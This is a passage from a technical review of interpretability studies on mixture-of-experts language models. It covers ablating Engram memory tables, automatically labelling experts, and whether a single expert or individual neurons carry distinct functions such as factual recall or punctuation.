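Here *d* is the length of *h*, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the key doesn't fit the context, the gate nearly closes. The 27-billion-parameter version uses the tables in two of its 30 layers. To make room for them, it has 55 routed experts per layer instead of 72.

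The researchers switched off Engram's output while the model ran and left everything else unchanged. On tests of factual knowledge, the model kept 29% to 44% of its original scores, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA. On reading comprehension, where the passage supplies the answer, it kept 81% to 93%.

Guessing accounts for a little of this gap, but the gap is still large after correcting for it. A model that drops from 80% to 65% on a four-option test keeps 81% of its score but only 73% of its margin over guessing. On TriviaQA, guessing scores almost nothing.

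Cheng, Tian and colleagues take the result as confirmation that Engram is the model's main store of factual knowledge. But an MoE model of equal size without Engram scored 48.8% on TriviaQA, compared with 50.7% for Engram-27B, so experts can evidently hold most of these facts when the model has no other store for them. Keeping 29% of 50.7% would leave Engram-27B with about 15%, less than half the 33.0% scored by a small dense model with the same number of active parameters. Engram-27B depends on the tables because it trained with them, much as DeepSeekMoE depends on its shared expert.

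### Rare facts in released models

Two released models now have tables of this kind, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, set all the entries to zero in both. PopQA, the first test in this table, asks about little-known subjects, and CMMLU is a Chinese exam covering many fields:

| Test | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 52.4 → 15.6 | 39.6 → 26.7 |
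| NQ-open | 32.7 → 23.4 | 32.9 → 27.8 |
| TriviaQA | 82.8 → 68.4 | 75.4 → 65.7 |
| CMMLU | 89.5 → 81.4 | 88.8 → 84.3 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept 83% of its TriviaQA score, within the range the earlier experiment found for reading comprehension. The drop in factual test scores therefore depends heavily on the model and on how obscure the facts are.

The effect of obscurity is clearer when the tables are compressed instead of erased. When Chen and colleagues compressed the tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to about one bit per number, accuracy fell by 6.24 points on the least popular quarter of PopQA's subjects and by 1.51 on the most popular. Accuracy on TriviaQA didn't fall. When asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, the intact model correctly answered Anthony Burgess. The compressed model answered Ellen Gilchrist, another writer, so it had lost the fact but could still give the right kind of answer.

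Experimenters could also sort tokens by gate value, which doesn't rely on uncertainty. In that question, the gate was 0.035 on "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three pieces of "Pianoplayers". An experimenter could use gate values to choose the tokens where a model draws on its memory, then ablate experts on those tokens and on others.

Even so, the tables may not contain the fact in full. The model looks up entries using at most four tokens, so at the end of "Pianoplayers" it fetches the same vectors whether the question is about the author or the year of publication. Other parts of the network must pick out the relevant detail. The tables might hold only enough to identify the book, with its author stored elsewhere. Erasing the tables would still make the answer wrong in that case.

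A test of single facts can also miss damage to a model's memory. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) deleted parts of the memory experts in a different kind of model. After 25% of the parameters in those experts were deleted, the model still recalled 99.7% of single facts, but its accuracy on new questions that combine two facts fell from 80.7% to 52.4%. After half were deleted, it recalled 79.1% of single facts and answered almost none of the two-fact questions correctly.

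### How near Engram comes to a double dissociation

Switching off Engram severely harms performance on factual tests but does little harm to reading comprehension. This is half of a double dissociation. The other half would be an ablation that harms reading comprehension and spares factual recall, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues don't report. Without that result, the difference might only mean that factual answers are more fragile, since a passage that contains the answer gives the model a second way to reach it. They also warn that the model never trained with its memory off, and they focus on these two groups of tests because those were the most and least affected.

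Attention heads that copy words from a passage would be good candidates for the missing ablation. Disabling them should damage reading comprehension and might leave TriviaQA scores almost unchanged. The experiment would also need a grammar test such as BLiMP, because reading comprehension is not the same as grammar. Chen and colleagues describe the answers after the tables are erased as well formed but factually wrong, which is encouraging, but they give no grammar score.

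A complete double dissociation of this kind would separate a memory table from attention heads, neither of which is an expert. To learn about experts, researchers would have to ablate the 55 routed experts remaining in each layer of Engram-27B and compare the effects with those of ablating the 72 in each layer of the equal-sized model without a memory. If the tables now handle factual recall, ablating experts should harm factual answers less in Engram-27B than in the other model, but harm grammar about equally in both.

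## Whether a whole expert has one function

Ablating an expert removes everything it does. In the models Herbst and colleagues examined, one expert contains between 768 neurons (Qwen3-30B-A3B) and 14,336 (Mixtral). The change in loss measures how much one job matters only if all of those neurons serve that job. If they serve several, the change combines unrelated effects, and a name such as "the geography expert" will be misleading.

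### Labelling experts automatically

Herbst and colleagues argue that a whole expert is a sensible unit of analysis. They began with single neurons, training simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as nouns, numerators in LaTeX fractions and loops in code. In MoE models, one neuron was often enough to detect a concept almost perfectly, while in dense models it usually took several.

That comparison favours MoE models. For each concept, the researchers used the best expert in any layer, which gave OLMoE 1,024 candidates, compared with 32 layers in the dense OLMo-7B. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent it. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases found. If 90% of an expert's tokens are examples of the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" has an F1 score of 0.95.

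They then labelled whole experts, using 2 million tokens from The Pile split into 32-token passages. For each expert, they ranked the passages by the expert's largest weighted output on any token. They gave a language model 20 of the top 40 passages, along with the words that the expert's output promoted most, and had it write a one-sentence label. To check the label, they mixed ten more of the expert's top passages with ten from other experts in the layer, and had the same model pick the ones that fitted.

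The labels covered every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of Qwen3 and three of Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most had an F1 score above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9. Expert 17 in OLMoE's last layer promotes closing brackets inside LaTeX formatting. Expert 57 in layer 1 continues chemical terms, and expert 59 in layer 14 completes the rules of role-playing games, for example by following "DR" with "Damage Reduction". In layer 44 of Qwen3, expert 12 responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow tasks, and that it is incomplete to view them either as specialists in broad subjects or as processors of particular tokens, as earlier work had.

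As further evidence, they sorted the vocabulary into clusters of similar words and measured how far the words each expert promotes depart from the layer's average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In OLMoE's late layers, experts looked far more specialized with 5,000 clusters than with ten. Part of that difference comes from the measure itself, because splitting categories more finely can raise the score but never lower it. (K-means clusters of different sizes don't nest exactly, so this is only approximately true here.)

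A high score with many clusters also doesn't mean an expert has a single function. Suppose a layer promotes "}", "]", "Paris" and "Rome" equally often, and one of its experts promotes only "}" and "Paris". With two clusters, punctuation and cities, the expert matches the layer's average and scores 0. With four clusters it scores 0.31, even though it has two unrelated functions.

### Why attribution is not ablation

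A label can describe the text on which an expert is active without describing the expert's effect on the output. Herbst and colleagues therefore tested 30 OLMoE experts, ten in each of three layers. They tested each expert on 20 new sentences written to fit its label. Each sentence has a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room".

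They measured the expert's contribution by direct logit attribution, which multiplies the expert's output *v* by the target's column of the unembedding matrix:

$$A_{v \to t} = \text{LN}_{\text{linear}}(v)^{\top} W_U[:, t]$$

$\text{LN}_{\text{linear}}$ is a linear approximation of the model's final normalization. In most cases, the labelled expert was the layer's largest contributor to the target word or among its top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router didn't select it in 80% of cases.

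Ranking in the top eight means little because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so any active expert with a positive contribution is in the top eight. The first-place results are more informative, and the control sentences show that the labels predict routing.

Neither result shows what would happen without the expert. Like the neuron scores that Li and colleagues used, attribution measures only an expert's direct effect on the logits, so an expert that later layers depend on could be essential and still have an attribution of zero. Conversely, an expert that adds 0.5 to every logit in the vocabulary has an attribution of 0.5 for "room", but ablating it changes no probabilities if later layers don't use its output. Attribution also doesn't measure how later layers might compensate for a missing expert. Herbst and colleagues call the experiment causal attribution, but they recommend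 treating labels as tentative and checking them with tests that include ablation.

### Removing an expert from two small models

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, removed single experts from a language model with 76 to 84 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. Each of its eight layers has 1,024 experts. The router gives every token and every expert a position in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose directions are closest to the token's. Each expert consists of one neuron, which reads along a direction *d* and writes along a direction *u*:

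$$\text{contribution} = g \, u \, \text{SiLU}(d \cdot h)$$

where *g* is the routing weight and SiLU is a smooth function that suppresses negative inputs.

One experiment used the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" and removed the highest-weighted expert from one layer at a time by setting its weights to zero. Removing expert 420 from layer 6 cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%, which would raise the loss by 1.39 nats if the text continued with "brain".

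This ablation has a large effect, but it covers only one word after one prompt. The prompt has no single correct answer, and "brain" is just a plausible next word, so the result doesn't measure factual recall. Setting the expert's weights to zero also removes it at every earlier position, so part of the effect could have come from its removal at "patient" or "diagnosed".

In another experiment, they blocked experts labelled by the words their output directions promote. Blocking a temporal expert lowered the probability of temporal words by 33.7%, and blocking a geographic one lowered the probability of geographic words by 23.2%. Blocking the experts for number words and connectives such as "moreover" had an effect of at most 0.4%, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. Ablating an expert may therefore have little effect, even when its label correctly describes what it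 writes.

Blocking random experts had no effect either, but this is a weak control. At most 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts run on a token, so a random one is almost never active. Blocking another active expert would test specificity better.

The design also limits what we can learn from the model about ordinary experts, because an expert that can write along only one direction has far less room for several jobs than one with hundreds of neurons. Even so, when Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected the ten words that each expert promoted most, they judged only 15% of experts to be clear specialists in one category. Another 8% read one kind of concept and wrote another, 12% mostly handled very common tokens and tokenizer leftovers, and 65% were moderately mixed.

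A second test, in *Sparsity Moves Computation* (Smithline and Mascioli, 2026), used one-layer transformers that learned to add 7 to three-digit numbers, one digit at a time. Each model had four experts, and the router selected one per token. Each output digit requires one of three operations: adding 7 to the ones digit, adding 1 for a carry, or copying the digit. Researchers therefore know exactly which operation each token needs, which is rarely true of ordinary text.

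Smithline and Mascioli trained five copies of each model from different random starting points. In every copy, they ablated the expert that received the most +7 tokens:

| Model | Fall in +7 accuracy | Fall in +1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with gated neurons | 0.38 ± 0.12 | 0.06 ± 0.07 |
| Experts with plain neurons | 0.31 ± 0.17 | 0.07 ± 0.06 |

The expert clearly mattered more for adding 7 than for carrying, but these averages show only a single dissociation, because they don't include ablations of the +1 expert. Specialization also varied greatly between copies. On a scale where 0 means the operation is unrelated to the choice of expert and 1 means each determines the other, the gated models averaged 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.20. In the clearest copy, one expert received 88% of the +7 tokens and another received 87% of the +1 tokens, while in others the operations were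 spread more evenly. Smithline and Mascioli describe specialization as a tendency that depends on the starting point, not a robust property of MoE models.

Attention had also learned part of the task. With all the experts switched off, the plain-neuron MoE models still got 44.3% of digits right, while dense models of the same size got 11.9% without their feed-forward networks. MoE models trained with the router frozen at random settings got a similar 49.1%, so this shift towards attention didn't require learned specialization. The shift may help explain why removing the +7 expert left much of the +7 accuracy intact.

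### Several specialisms in one expert

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, propose that a typical expert handles a collection of unrelated narrow topics. They give two reasons why training might produce this. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Load balancing also pushes the router to spread a batch of similar texts across many experts, which prevents one expert from taking a whole subject.

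Researchers used sparse autoencoders to test whether each expert is devoted to a single topic. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single topic, all 20 features should fall in one cluster. They fell in an average of 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. Features chosen at random would fall in about 16.6, so experts do have some thematic coherence, but much less than a single label suggests. One expert's description covers C preprocessor directives as well as spices and herbs.

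Lasy and colleagues also rescored the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues under stricter conditions. They drew examples from all the text that reached an expert instead of only its strongest activations, and mixed 15 passages that reached it with 85 that did not:

| Way of predicting when an expert runs | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.261 | 0.261 |
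| List of the expert's most common tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Labels made by Herbst's method | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| RouterInterp descriptions | 0.492 | 0.602 |

In the original test, with ten passages of each kind, always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67, so the scores of 0.8 and above were better than guessing, but by less than they might appear. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the labels made by Herbst's method scored zero in the new test because they were too narrow. A label based on the passages that activate an expert most strongly can describe those passages accurately and still miss most of what the expert does.

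RouterInterp explains when the router selects an expert but not what the expert then does. An expert that closes brackets in LaTeX, Python and film credits would respond to three unrelated topics while performing one operation. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave open whether experts group tokens by their content or by the processing they need. Ablation could help answer this, because if the topics share one operation, removing the expert should cause the same kind of error in all of them.

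Unrelated tokens might also share an expert because of the geometry of routing. Suppose an expert's row of the router matrix is (1, 0, 0), the vector at a LaTeX bracket is (1, 3, 0), and the vector at "The capital of France is" is (1, 0, 3). Both vectors get a score of 1, although their cosine similarity is only 0.1. Wang and colleagues found that very different vectors sometimes got similar router scores in five models.

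They also compared solutions that 60 reasoning models wrote for 30 competition problems. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, about the same as solutions to different problems by one model. How a solution is written therefore affects routing about as much as its mathematical content does, so an expert used heavily on geometry problems may be responding to something other than geometry.

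One of their ablations shows that an expert's importance can differ between prompts and the model's answers. In the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, they kept only the 12 of 32 experts that ran most often on a single handwritten paragraph. The loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four topics, but rose substantially once the text included the model's answers. An experimenter who tested only prompts would have concluded that the other 20 experts hardly mattered.

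Experts may still have functions. The geometric argument concerns only which tokens reach an expert, and tokens with very different vectors can require the same operation.

### Fine-grained specialization in features and neurons

The best evidence that experts specialize comes from Zhuo and colleagues, who looked at experts' outputs. They used sparse autoencoders with about a million features each on layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They split each feature's activation into contributions from different experts, and counted an expert as dominating a feature if it contributed at least 20% of its activation on average.

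Between 57% and 62% of features had exactly one dominant expert. About half of the features that an expert dominated had no other dominant expert, and nearly 40% of pairs of experts had no dominated features in common. In layer 30, a language model classified 86.7% of a sample of expert 50's features as concerning Java, compared with 1.9% of features sampled from other experts. For a geometry expert, the figures were 78.1% and 2.0%.

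These results are hard to reconcile with the view that experts are arbitrary mixtures of functions. They also suggest where generic processing might take place. In layer 30, 21 of the 128 experts mainly handled the form of text, such as punctuation, delimiters and document structure. Sorting experts by a list of academic subjects would have missed them.

The specialization isn't complete, however. An average expert in layer 30 dominates about 9,200 features. Even if it were as specialized as expert 50, more than 1,000 of those features would fall outside its main topic. Some experts clearly mix topics, such as expert 72, whose label is "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness".

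The difference from RouterInterp may come from both the models and the measurements. Qwen3 has four times as many experts per layer as gpt-oss-20b, so each could take a narrower role. Zhuo and colleagues counted thousands of features that experts produce, while Lasy and colleagues used the 20 features that best predict when an expert is selected. Neither study ablated experts to check the functions it assigned to them. Zhuo and colleagues hypothesize that removing an expert should mainly affect the features it dominates.

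Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked inside experts at single neurons. They scored neuron *i* on a body of text by the total size of its contributions:

$$I_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \left( g(t)\, a_i(t) \right)^2}$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is the neuron's activation at token *t*, $w_i$ is the vector it writes, and $g(t)$ is its expert's routing weight. In six models, they found the top 6.25% of neurons for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code.

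Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. The neurons that were important in only one domain were also concentrated in certain experts. On average, 13% to 23% of experts held 66% to 83% of them. But most of these experts served other domains too, and the agreement between samples was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than the choice of experts alone would produce. A domain therefore depends on particular neurons within an expert, and ablating the whole expert also removes neurons that other domains use.

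The format of the text also mattered. On the same subject, multiple-choice questions and open-ended text shared only 35% of their top neurons on average, while two samples in the same format shared 61% to 67%. An experimenter looking for factual experts might therefore find different neurons with MMLU than with TriviaQA, even if both tested the same facts.

A large contribution doesn't prove that a neuron matters, but Zhou and colleagues also report ablations showing that models rely on a domain's top neurons. When they pruned a quarter of the neurons in GLM-4.7-Flash, chosen across all experts, the model scored 69.37 on MMLU. When a quarter of the experts were pruned instead, using a method called REAP, it scored 61.62. On two coding tests, the two pruned versions scored within 1.2 points of each other. This would make sense if knowledge were spread across many experts that also do other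 things. However, the two methods used different text to choose what to remove, and in Qwen3, removing half of the experts did less overall harm than removing half of the neurons.

### An expert with a fact and a punctuation rule

Suppose the router sends 1,000 tokens to one expert. Ten of them complete the sentence "The capital of Burkina Faso is", 190 are closing brackets, and the other 800 need nothing from this expert. One group of its neurons promotes "Ouagadougou" and another promotes brackets. These are the invented effects of ablation, measured as the drop in the log-odds of the correct token:

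| Ablated | 10 fact tokens | 190 brackets | 800 other tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole expert | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Fact neurons only | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Bracket neurons only | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.19 |

The expert's effect is far above its average of 0.22 on the fact, above it on the brackets and below it on everything else, so the average doesn't describe any token in the sample.

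Sorting the tokens first only partly solves the problem. This expert would look like a factual expert in a test on facts, a punctuation expert in a test on punctuation, and a generalist if both tests were run, because ablating it harms performance on both. The double dissociation, which lies entirely within this one expert, appears only in the last two rows.

Automatic labelling would probably miss the fact about Burkina Faso. If the expert's output is about equally large on both kinds of token, 20 of its most active passages would include about one mention of Burkina Faso and 19 closing brackets. The label would describe closing brackets, and it would score well on new passages drawn the same way.

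### When to ablate neurons or features

Ablating a whole expert is the right test for deciding which experts to delete, or for measuring how much the model depends on an expert as a unit. It works best as a first step when the goal is to find out what an expert does. If ablation harms predictions for only one kind of token across a varied set, the experimenter has little reason to test the expert further. If it harms predictions for both facts and punctuation, or both Java and fitness, the experimenter needs to divide the expert and test its parts separately.

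Neurons are the easiest parts to separate. With freezing, removing a group *S* of neurons from an expert changes the layer's output by exactly

$$-g \sum_{i \in S} a_i w_i$$

and leaves the rest of the expert running. OLMoE has just over a million neurons in its experts, so the experimenter should choose groups on one set of texts and test them on another, as with pairs of experts. Ablating other neurons in the same expert with contributions of similar size would be a good control, because it keeps the layer, the token and the routing weight the same.

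Single neurons can still be the wrong units. Smithline and Mascioli also trained models on addition modulo 113, which transformers often solve by representing numbers as waves of different frequencies. In dense networks with plain neurons, one frequency accounted for 34% of a typical neuron's response. In equally accurate networks with gated neurons, the figure was 17%, because the wave pattern was spread across combinations of neurons. Ablating gated neurons one at a time could therefore miss a function that is present in the expert. Nearly all the MoE models that Herbst and colleagues studied use gated neurons.

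Features can capture such combinations. With the decomposition by Zhuo and colleagues, an experimenter could subtract one expert's share of a feature and leave the other experts' shares in place. How well this works depends on the autoencoder, which reconstructs the layer's output imperfectly and sometimes splits one concept across several features. Subtracting a random vector of the same length would control for the effect of changing the output by that amount.

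Expert 72 would be a good place to try this because its label covers both algorithms and fitness advice. If the label is right, ablating the whole expert should raise the loss on both. Subtracting only its algorithm features should raise the loss only on algorithms, and subtracting only its fitness features should do the reverse.
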